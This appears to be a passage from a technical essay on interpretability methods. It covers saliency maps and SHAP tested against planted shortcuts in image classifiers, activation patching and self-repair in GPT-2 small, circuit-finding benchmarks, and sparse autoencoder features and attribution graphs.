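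The comparison on clean images represents someone who doesn't know about the signal and has no images that contain it. A high value means the defective network's maps look normal, as they did with guided backpropagation. The gradient methods' maps differed between the defective and normal networks, but this difference would be hard to use, because an engineer with one network has no normal version to compare it with, and a map of a clean image can't highlight a tag that isn't there. Two normal networks might also differ by a similar amount, and the paper gives no figure for that. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some explanation methods may be effective even when the signal is unknown.

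Using clean images is also a harsh way to simulate an engineer who doesn't know about the signal, because an engineer who looks through the training data will come across tagged X-rays and may just not realise that the tags matter. A map that highlights the tag would then be a useful clue, but it could also be a false alarm, since maps from normal networks often highlighted the tag too. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks were slightly closer to the ideal map of the tag (SSIM 0.76) than those of spurious networks (0.71). Some of this similarity may come from empty areas, which SSIM also counts as matches. Still, a highlighted tag is only a reason to erase the tag and run the network again.

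The study also tested two other kinds of explanation. One was TCAV, in which a user collects example images of a concept, such as hospital tags, and the method measures how sensitive a class score is to that concept inside the network. TCAV revealed reliance on tags and stripes when the user tested for those concepts. When the user tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, spurious and normal networks gave similar results.

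Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. For a tagged test image, a spurious network's top-ranked training images more often had tags. But the spurious networks did better than the normal ones on a common quality check, which is whether the top-ranked images belong to the correct class.

### What people noticed

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed network, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

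| Explanation | No warning, normal network | No warning, spurious network | Warning, normal network | Warning, spurious network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV results rejected the spurious network. The researchers conclude that no method worked for people without a warning. SmoothGrad and TCAV may have helped these people a little, since those who used either method rated the spurious network one point lower than the normal one. But people who were warned and saw only predictions rated the spurious network one point higher, so a one-point difference may be noise.

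The saliency maps worked best when people already suspected a signal, but if those people can add or remove the signal, testing the network that way is better than using a map. The spurious score is such a test, and the researchers used it to identify which networks were spurious.

### Making the right answer certain

A high spurious score shows that adding the tag is enough to change the prediction, but the network may still use the bones too. A map that highlights both may therefore be correct, even though it scores badly against an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

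Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoided this problem by making the planted signal the only useful one. They took photographs of two similar bird species and labelled each photograph positive or negative at random. They altered only the positive photographs, by adding a watermark or pixel noise, blurring part of the image, or changing its brightness or hue. Apart from luck, a network could exceed 50% accuracy on new photographs only by using the alteration. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95%, so these must have relied on it almost entirely.

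For each map, Zhou and colleagues measured the share of attribution inside the region $F$ that the alteration could affect:

$$\text{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i|s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. A correct map should have a share close to 100%, while a random map's share would roughly match the region's share of the image. SHAP did best of the five methods, with an average of 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. No method came consistently close to 100%.

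The methods were often better at locating a watermark that was present than at showing that a prediction depended on its absence. A network can learn to respond to the watermark and give the negative label by default, in which case no pixel stands out in a clean photograph. Methods that hide parts of an image can cover a watermark, but they can't easily create one. SHAP was also better at finding watermarks in larger type, although people most need help with the faint ones.

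In another experiment, each photograph kept its original label with probability $r$, so the bird also carried some information. Applying Shapley's formula to a perfect network's accuracy gives the altered region's minimum share. Accuracy is 0.5 when nothing is known, 1 when the altered region is known, and at most $r$ when only the rest is known. The region therefore adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and at least $1-r$ if it is revealed second. Dividing the average of these two gains by the total gain of 0.5 gives a share of at least $1.5-r$.

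SHAP's share for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but its shares for the other alterations didn't follow this pattern. That doesn't prove that SHAP was miscalculated, because SHAP divides the network's output among many pixels, while the formula above divides accuracy between two regions. Splitting an input into parts can change its total score.

Zhou and colleagues recommend doing a "dry run" before examining a real network, by training a network that must use a known artefact and checking that the attribution method finds it. Later experiments show that some methods can pass such a test. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the share of attribution inside a planted patch rose as the patch became more common in the training data. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes a network trained with a small white circle in every photograph of sunglasses. The initial map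 highlighted ordinary features of the class, and it moved to the circle only after the network had been adjusted several times. In both cases the signal was small and visible, and the researchers knew where it was.

Larger networks don't solve the problem by themselves. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that explanations from larger models don't consistently locate the relevant object better than those from smaller ones.

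### Computing a score and reading it

A SHAP map can miss a signal for two reasons. The estimated Shapley values may be wrong, because software usually computes them for a neural network from only a sample of feature sets. Or even the exact values might not highlight the signal.

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, show how to rule out estimation error for some networks. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each Shapley value. It sorts the sets of known inputs into branches, where each branch $B$ contains every set that includes certain inputs and excludes certain others. For each branch, it passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer to find limits on how much input $i$ could add to the output. Writing these limits as $\underline\Delta_B$ and $\overline\Delta_B$,

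$$\sum_B\Lambda_B\,\underline\Delta_B\;\le\;\phi_i\;\le\;\sum_B\Lambda_B\,\overline\Delta_B,\qquad \Lambda_B=\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}.$$

Here $\Lambda_B$ is the branch's total weight in Shapley's formula, $s$ is the number of inputs the branch either includes or excludes, and $r$ is the number it includes. The algorithm starts with a single branch of weight 1. Splitting it by whether one other input is known gives two branches of weight 1/2, and further splits tighten the bounds until they meet.

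In the worst case, VeriSHAP still has to check every set. But for an MNIST network and an image divided into 64 patches, it found the exact values in 34 seconds, although the patches form more than $10^{19}$ sets. This was possible because the output was constant across many of them. For networks trained on tables, VeriSHAP found exact values with up to 25 columns, while the standard exact method ran out of memory above 20. On three other tables, each with fewer than 60 columns, VeriSHAP couldn't produce tight bounds.

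Boetius and colleagues say they aren't defending SHAP's axioms. An exact score can still mislead. Suppose a network returns 1 if an image has a tag in the corner and 0 otherwise. If neither the image under study nor any of the background images has a tag, then no mixture of them has one, so the output is always 0. Every pixel's Shapley value is then 0, even though the network relies only on the tag. If half the background images had a tag, the corner, treated as a single input, would score −0.5.

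Computing the scores more accurately can't solve this, because the background images have to contain the signal. The impossibility theorem from the previous section also applies to exact scores. It is unclear how much of SHAP's shortfall in the bird experiment came from estimation, since those networks were much larger than the ones VeriSHAP has solved.

### How much suspicion the successes needed

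Attribution has also exposed shortcuts that nobody planted. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied PubMedCLIP, a network trained on a large collection of X-rays without diagnostic labels. They traced the similarity between two images back to pairs of regions, and found that the network treated X-rays of COVID-19 patients as similar because of text annotations on the images. A classifier built on this network had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but it wrongly flagged 40% of the cases without COVID-19 from one of its two data sources.

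The general-purpose network CLIP matched photographs of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. Kauffmann and colleagues confirmed this by adding the logo to every truck photograph, which reduced the accuracy of a truck classifier from 85.0% to 80.5%.

Their third case was a model that detects manufacturing defects by comparing photographs pixel by pixel. The attribution maps highlighted the defects but also some irrelevant background. The researchers rewrote each image as a sum of wave patterns, a reversible change of axes like those in Brenning's work, and found that the background scores came mostly from high frequencies. When they switched to a smoother way of resizing the photographs, which removes these frequencies, the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

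These discoveries benefited from earlier knowledge, though they didn't require a specific hypothesis. Other researchers had already reported the garbage-truck logo. The COVID-19 data combined two collections, so differences between the sources were an obvious risk. Someone also had to decide to look at frequencies, which a pixel map can't highlight because they have no single location. In each case the attribution suggested a shortcut, and a test on different or altered data showed that it mattered.

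Looking at many attribution maps together can help people notice a pattern. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that groups similar maps so that a person can inspect each group. The person doesn't have to name a suspected shortcut beforehand, but does have to recognise what the maps in a group have in common. A shortcut may also appear in different places in different images, which can make it harder to spot. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses this by adding up attribution within meaningful segments of each image, and reports finding shortcuts that occur in only a small fraction of images. This requires a segment that captures the shortcut. In the 2022 study, automatic segmentation, tested on the planted signals, isolated the tag in only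 25% of the examples and didn't work for stripes or blur.

Some shortcuts are invisible to people, such as the signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) looks for these by comparing the network under study with one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict sex. If the regions important to the network under study match those important to the sex network, even after allowing for what it shares with the balanced one, it may be using sex as a shortcut. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) extends this to shortcuts that vary between groups of images. Both methods use statistics instead of visual inspection, but they need labels for the suspected attribute.

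*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) comes closer to an open-ended search. Its method turns recurring patterns in explanations into concepts and describes them. The researchers planted five spurious signals, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of those four and described the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for models without a shortcut.

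Researchers have found other shortcuts without using attribution. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise AI-generated photographs in product reviews. Its score of 0.9999, on a measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect, made them suspicious. The real photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs, and earlier research had warned about such differences. When they converted the generated test photographs to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254.

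The first repair converted the generated training photographs too. The retrained network scored 0.9976 on converted files, but its median estimate of the probability that generated photographs in their original format were fake was only 0.0004, because it had learned to recognise the conversion. Giving both classes the same final conversion raised the score on original files by 0.176.

Kuturin and colleagues also tested whether deleting the regions a map highlighted changed the network's output more than deleting random regions did. For the first repaired network, which classified 96 of 100 partly edited photographs as real, no map measurably outperformed a random one. For the final network, 12 of 17 mapping methods measurably outperformed random maps on edited photographs, and eight did so on fully generated ones.

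## Switching off parts of a language model

Besides changing a network's inputs, as in the tests on X-rays and bird photographs, researchers can change what happens inside it and score its internal parts much as they would score the columns of a table. Most of this work concerns language models.

A language model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which is higher for more probable tokens. A long list of numbers represents each token. Each layer adds its results to these lists, and the running total, known as the residual stream, passes to the next layer. Layers contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and neurons, each of which calculates one number and adds a fixed pattern to the stream, scaled by that number. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because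 it is small, has 144 attention heads in 12 layers. The heads have no names, so researchers identify them by position, such as "layer 9, head 9".

### Ablation, activation patching and attribution patching

To ablate part of a language model, the analyst runs the model on a prompt and records the logits, then runs it again on the same prompt but replaces the output of one head, neuron or layer, for example with zeros. The later layers use the altered output, and the resulting change in the logits is the part's score.

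Activation patching replaces an internal value with one from a run on another prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. In the first, the model answers "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the analyst saves the internal values. In the second, it answers "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt with the value at one layer and token position copied from the first run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that value was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. If the answer doesn't change, the information was elsewhere, or that value wasn't enough by itself.

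An analyst can patch in either direction. Noising runs the model on the original prompt but replaces one part's output with its output on an altered prompt, which tests whether the original behavior depends on that part. Denoising runs the model on the altered prompt but restores one part's original output, which tests whether that part is enough to bring back the original behavior.

Noising closely resembles permutation importance. Breiman replaced a column's value with its value from another row and measured the change. Noising does the same with a head's output, taking the replacement from another prompt. Shuffling a column leaves the other columns as they were, because they are all inputs. But noising a head can also change the outputs of heads in later layers, because they take the altered stream as input.

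Patching every part separately takes one run per part and prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If $m$ is the output being measured, $a$ the part's original output and $a'$ its replacement, then

$$m(a')-m(a)\approx(a'-a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

One backward pass gives the slope for every part. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from $a$ to $a'$. Suppose $m$ equals $a$ up to a maximum of 1, and the analyst replaces $a=2$ with 0. The output falls by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Integrated gradients gets this case right because it multiplies the average slope between 2 and 0, which is 1/2, by the change of −2 to get −1. A common version of attribution patching uses integrated gradients with about five steps.

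### When either of two heads is enough

Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two heads works, and 0 otherwise. Removing either head alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Shapley's formula averages each head's contribution over the two orders in which the heads can be added. The first head added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, so each head scores 1/2. The table compares this model with one that outputs 1 only when both heads work.

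| Test | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output when one head is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Rise in output when one head is restored | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in output when both are removed | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each head | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With two heads, the Shapley value is the average of the removal and restoration scores. It gives credit to heads that single removals miss, as it did for duplicate columns, but it can't distinguish the two models. They can be distinguished by an interaction score, which is the output with both heads, minus the outputs with each head alone, plus the output with neither. This score is −1 in the first model and 1 in the second. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that most methods for finding important parts rely on noising, and so can't fully recover a set of parts when any one of them is enough.

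GPT-2 small has heads of this kind. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure this by the margin between the logits of the two names. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three "name mover" heads that do most to write the correct name, and the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, already documented as backups, roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

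*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of both restoring and removing the same heads. Restoring layer 9, head 9 raised the margin by 2.575, the most of any head, but removing it lowered the margin by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. If we treat the head as one player and everything else that differs between the two prompts as the other, the head's Shapley value is the average of these numbers, about 1.43.

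Patching more heads can do less damage. Patching the 26 heads that researchers consider responsible for this task lowered the margin by 4.75, but patching all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the 26 are working, but push it towards the wrong name when the 26 are patched.

### How much models repair themselves

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied such compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They calculated how much each layer's output adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer. They compared this with the fall in that logit when they replaced the layer's output with one from another prompt. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because later layers may also depend on the original output, but for most prompts and layers it was smaller.

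When researchers removed an attention layer from a language model, a later one often contributed more. Some late layers of neurons, which normally push down the top answer's logit, also pushed it down less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, caused this kind of compensation, but this model had trained without it.

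Models compensate less consistently for the loss of a single attention head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. On average, models made up some of the loss for many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the prediction improved without the head.

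They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to normalization. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains, even if no other head compensates.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the rest isn't repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the head adds. Removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. This looks like 70% repair, but the neuron is doing the same calculation as before. If they are right, 0.3 is the head's correct net contribution, whereas a score of zero for a head with a true backup, which takes over only when the head is removed, hides what the head does.

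To tell these cases apart, Ahmad and colleagues weakened a signal in steps. A backup that switches on should respond only past some point, while a constant counterweight should respond in proportion. They tested neurons and similar units in four models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 units, 68 responded reliably to the signal's strength, and 52 of these opposed it. Straight lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at two others fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test were counterweights. This is good evidence that counterweights are common, but it doesn't yet show that they explain all self-repair, since it comes from two narrow tasks and three of the ten heads didn't fit.

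Parts of a language model can also counteract each other when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added. They didn't find this in GPT-2, where the best-known backup heads are, so it can't explain those heads.

Some behaviours have no obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models used to process information about whether something is animate, searched again with the same method, and found almost nothing that could replace them. Redundancy can change as a model learns. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied a very small model in which removing two particular heads early in training did much more damage than removing either one. By the end of training,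 removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both.

#### Finding the backups

An analyst can look for backups by removing the main heads first. Gong and colleagues score every other head's effect before and after this removal, and rank the heads by how much it grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.94 at identifying GPT-2 small's eight documented backups, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Across several other mechanisms, the rank correlation between their scores and the measured repair averaged only 0.12. The analyst also has to know already which heads are the main ones.

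Even the list of eight may be an imperfect answer key. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working.

Another approach stops the backups from responding. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to two children throwing rocks at a bottle. The first rock breaks it, but the second would have broken it anyway. The first throw makes a difference only if we hold fixed that the second rock misses. Similarly, the method removes a head while holding some later heads at their original outputs, and averages over many choices of which ones to hold. With ordinary scoring, GPT-2 small's backups as a group scored 0.74 and its name movers 0.14. With some later heads held fixed, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

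### What to put in a part's place

The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Suppose that a neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one, and that higher activity makes the model more likely to answer "true".

| Replacement | Change on the true statement | Change on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −6 | −4 |
| The average, 5 | −1 | +1 |
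| The value from the other statement | −2 | +2 |
| A random draw from the two | 0 or −2 | 0 or +2 |

Replacing the activity with the average removes the difference between the statements. Replacing it with zero pushes both towards "false", so the model gets worse on the true statement and better on the false one. Ahmad and colleagues put such replacements on a scale where 1 is the original signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal from the opposite statement. Zero scores −5 for the true statement and 5 for the false one, so it reverses the first signal and amplifies the second. The average isn't always neutral either. If another pair of statements gives activities of 6.1 and 5.9, replacing 6.1 with the overall average of 5 scores −10.

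Replacing a head's output with zeros can also have a large effect on normalization. Rushing and Nanda removed one head on the tokens where it contributed most. This shrank the residual stream on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, 99% when they used its average output and 100% when they used zeros. With another head, zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been adding to it. Not every choice about how to remove a head matters this much. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) zeroed heads in two ways, one of which kept the original attention weights in later layers, and got similar results.

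If the replacement comes from another prompt, the choice of prompt partly determines what the attribution measures. In GPT-2 small's name task, the altered prompt can swap the two names or use names that never repeat. Swapping still leaves one name repeated, so a head that detects repetition does the same thing in both prompts and gets little credit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that a head in layer 5 ranked second with unrepeated names but fell out of the top 26 when the names were swapped. Both rankings are valid. The ranking from swapped names shows which heads determine who gets the drink, while the ranking from unrepeated names also includes heads that detect that a name has occurred twice.

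### Internal states that never occur

Patching has a version of the extrapolation problem that arises with tabular data. Each value copied from a real prompt is realistic by itself, but the model may never produce it together with the other values in the patched run.

The risk is greater when analysts patch only one direction within a part's output, called a subspace, hoping to change a single piece of information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this can change the output as intended by activating a normally dormant pathway. For example, a network might receive $x$, which is 1 or −1, and calculate three internal numbers, $A=x$, $B=0$ and $C=x$. Its output is $C+2B$. In normal use, $A$ has no effect and $B$ never changes, so the output depends only on $C$.

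In the run with $x=1$, the state is $(A,B,C)=(1,0,1)$. Patching in the sum $A+B$ from the run with $x=-1$ lowers the sum from 1 to −1. Patching along this direction changes $A$ and $B$ equally, so each falls by 1 and the state becomes $(0,-1,1)$. The output is now $1-2=-1$, the same as in the run with $x=-1$. An analyst could conclude that the network stores $x$ in this direction and uses that stored value, although the output never depended on this direction before the patch.

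Two further tests expose the mistake in this example. First, patching $A$ and $B$ in full gives $(-1,0,1)$ and leaves the output at 1. Second, the value $B=-1$ never occurs in an ordinary run.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method. The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, since Makelov and colleagues also say that subspace patching can be sound with additional evidence. The small network shows that a successful patch isn't sufficient evidence, but it doesn't show how often real models behave the same way.

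Later work suggests that unnatural states are common, though not always harmful. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that standard interventions often move a model's internal values away from their usual distribution. They adapted a training penalty that keeps the altered values closer to that distribution. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) explains why harmless cases are hard to tell from misleading ones. The unusual part of a state is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but in a real network there is no ground truth showing which patches worked for the right reason.

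### How the methods score

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for comparing these methods. One of its two tracks tests whether a method can find a circuit, a small set of parts and connections that is responsible for a behaviour. The benchmark keeps a method's top-ranked connections, patches all the others from an altered prompt, and calculates the circuit's faithfulness:

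$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{everything patched})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{everything patched})}.$$

A circuit that behaves like the whole model has $f=1$. The main score is the average distance of $f$ from 1 over many circuit sizes, so lower is better. Mueller and colleagues also trained one model to use a circuit they had chosen. For that model, the score instead measures how well a method separates the circuit's connections from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

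| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with averages as replacements | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

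Surprisingly, approximations often beat the exact calculation. This may be partly because Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching, which is slow. They also note that exact scores for single connections don't necessarily predict the effect of changing many at once. Attribution patching with averages did worse on the first three tests, but those tests use altered prompts, which favours methods that also use them.

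Newer methods have made modest gains. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on the benchmark in which combining several methods improved the multiple-choice score for Qwen-2.5 from 0.05 to 0.04. Another entry was among the best on most tests but scored 0.45 on multiple choice for a larger model, Llama-3.1, where plain attribution patching had scored 0.09.

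The benchmark doesn't penalize a method for missing backup heads. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, a circuit with only one of them has a perfect faithfulness of 1. *Slaying the Hydra* therefore adds a score for how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit itself is patched. The one-head circuit scores zero, because the other head still produces the behaviour. A method that searches for whole sets of heads did better than a recent competitor's published circuits on both this score and the benchmark's main score.

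*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) also explains that there is no established way to find a provably correct circuit in a real language model, so researchers build artificial models with known circuits. These may be too easy, since interactions between parts were practically zero in 99 of the 129 artificial programs that *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* examined. Even for GPT-2 small's name task, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that no single combination of method and metric recovers the full known circuit.

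### Shapley values on language models

Computing exact Shapley values for GPT-2 small's 144 heads would require evaluating more than $10^{43}$ sets of heads, so recent work uses fewer players or approximates the values. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a single head into its three input channels, which determine what the head searches for, what it matches against, and what information it copies. Taking each channel from either the original or the altered prompt gives eight combinations, few enough to compute exact values.

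*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) scores a network's units by how well the network performs with different subsets of them. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses approximate Shapley values to decide which attention heads to delete. It approximates each head's value by adding its individual score to half of its interaction with every other head, which is exact when there are only two heads. In the example where either head is enough, each head scores $1-\tfrac12=\tfrac12$. However, the scores in that study divide up the entropy of the heads' attention patterns, a measure of how varied they are. A head can have a varied pattern without affecting the answer, so a high score doesn't mean that the model relies on it.

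*Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) also computes SHAP scores for attention heads, but they measure each head's contribution to a separate classifier that predicts whether the language model's answer is correct. A head may help predict errors without causing them.

Other work scores the input text rather than parts of the model. *Shapley in Context* (2026) applies Shapley values with a fixed baseline to financial text, and suggests grouping words to reduce computation. *SPEX* (2025) aims to make it practical to explain interactions between input features in language models.

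### Are networks easier to study than anonymized tables?

McGrath and colleagues argue that neural networks are in some ways ideal for causal analysis. The analyst knows every parameter, can read every intermediate value, and can intervene as often as necessary. Someone with an anonymized table has no such access to the process that produced the data. A Numerai entrant, for example, can't change a company's earnings to see what happens to its returns.

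Researchers can also use the weights to choose which parts to test. Ahmad and colleagues searched the weights for neurons that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", and finalized their list before changing anything in the models. They found that the alignment between two parts' weights partly predicted how strongly one responded to the other, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. But some neurons with clear links to these words had no effect on the answers, and others worked against the correct answer, so interventions were still necessary.

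Tree ensembles offer much of the same access. Anyone with the model file can read every threshold, follow a row through every tree and run any number of altered rows. Tree ensembles are also simpler in that no tree takes another tree's output as its input, so removing one from a boosted ensemble changes the total by exactly that tree's contribution. The other trees can't compensate unless someone retrains the model.

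The fairest comparison is therefore between two models whose internals the analyst can inspect, one trained on unlabelled columns and the other on text. The language model's main advantage is that people can read its prompts and answers. An analyst can write one prompt that repeats a name and another that doesn't, and understand the difference between them. With an unlabelled column, the analyst can change a value from bin 3 to bin 4 but doesn't know what change in the world that represents.

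This advantage applies only at the two ends of the network. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters in between have no obvious meaning and that it isn't clear which groups of neurons to treat as one unit. They therefore removed whole layers, although they suspected that layers were too coarse to capture everything that mattered.

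## Finding and naming a language model's learned features

Layers are coarse units, so many researchers look for finer ones with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few learned features from a large dictionary. Researchers can score these features much as they would columns. But another autoencoder might have found different features, and a feature's label might be wrong.

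### Training a sparse autoencoder

Let $x$ be the $d$ numbers at one layer for one token. The autoencoder computes

$$z=\text{ReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\bigr),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The list $z$ gives the activity of each of $n$ features, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's pattern. The autoencoder multiplies the patterns by their activities and adds them up to get $\hat x$, its approximation of $x$. Training looks for the weights that minimize the average of

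$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

The first term penalizes errors in the approximation. The second penalizes activity, so most features are at zero for any given token. The patterns must have a fixed length, usually 1, because otherwise halving every activity and doubling every pattern would reduce the penalty without changing $\hat x$.

A common variant, TopK, keeps only the $k$ largest activities and drops the penalty. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies TopK to a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on recordings of brain activity.

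The dictionary usually has more features than $x$ has numbers, because many researchers believe that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. They think models do this through superposition, which means spreading each concept over several neurons and reusing those neurons for other concepts.

The training loss does not refer to what features mean, so the features have no names when training ends. Their numbering is also arbitrary, because swapping two features along with their weights leaves the loss unchanged.

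### Labelling features and testing the labels

To label a feature, a researcher runs the model on a large amount of text, collects the passages in which the feature is most active, and asks a person or another language model what those passages have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early study that did this automatically.

Labels written by a model can be hard to use. The website Neuronpedia publishes labels for many dictionaries, including one for layer 32 of the open model Qwen3-32B. A small Google model labelled feature 52000 in that dictionary "camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle". The feature may have no single meaning, or the labelling model may have failed to identify it. Neuronpedia's examples for this dictionary come from 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens, so a feature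 active once in a million tokens would appear only about twice.

Researchers can test a label by using it to make predictions. In a simulation test, a language model uses only the label to predict the feature's activity on each token of new text, and researchers compare its predictions with the real values. In a detection test, the model uses the label to identify which of several passages activate the feature. Researchers can also have it write text that should activate the feature, or predict how changing the feature's activity will affect the studied model's output.

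Detection scores depend on the comparison passages. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "plaintiff", and its label is "legal documents". The label would pick out nearly all the right passages from among random web pages, but it would do no better than chance at telling them apart from other legal documents.

Labels based on the strongest examples can also be too narrow. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that researchers thought meant "God" might also activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text.

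### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic score how much features influence each other while a model responds to a prompt. Their features come from a transcoder, which resembles an autoencoder but learns to reproduce a layer's output from that layer's input. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues that transcoders give more interpretable features. In Anthropic's version, each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one.

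The researchers replace the model's neurons with the transcoder. For the prompt they are studying, they add back the transcoder's errors and hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values. This replacement gives exactly the original output, and the input to each feature is now a weighted sum of earlier activities. The score for the influence of a source $s$ on a target $t$ is therefore

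$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activity and $w_{s\to t}$ is the total weight of all direct routes from $s$ to $t$. A source with activity 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the target's input. Apart from a constant, the scores for all sources add up to the whole input, much as Shapley values add up to the difference between a prediction and the average.

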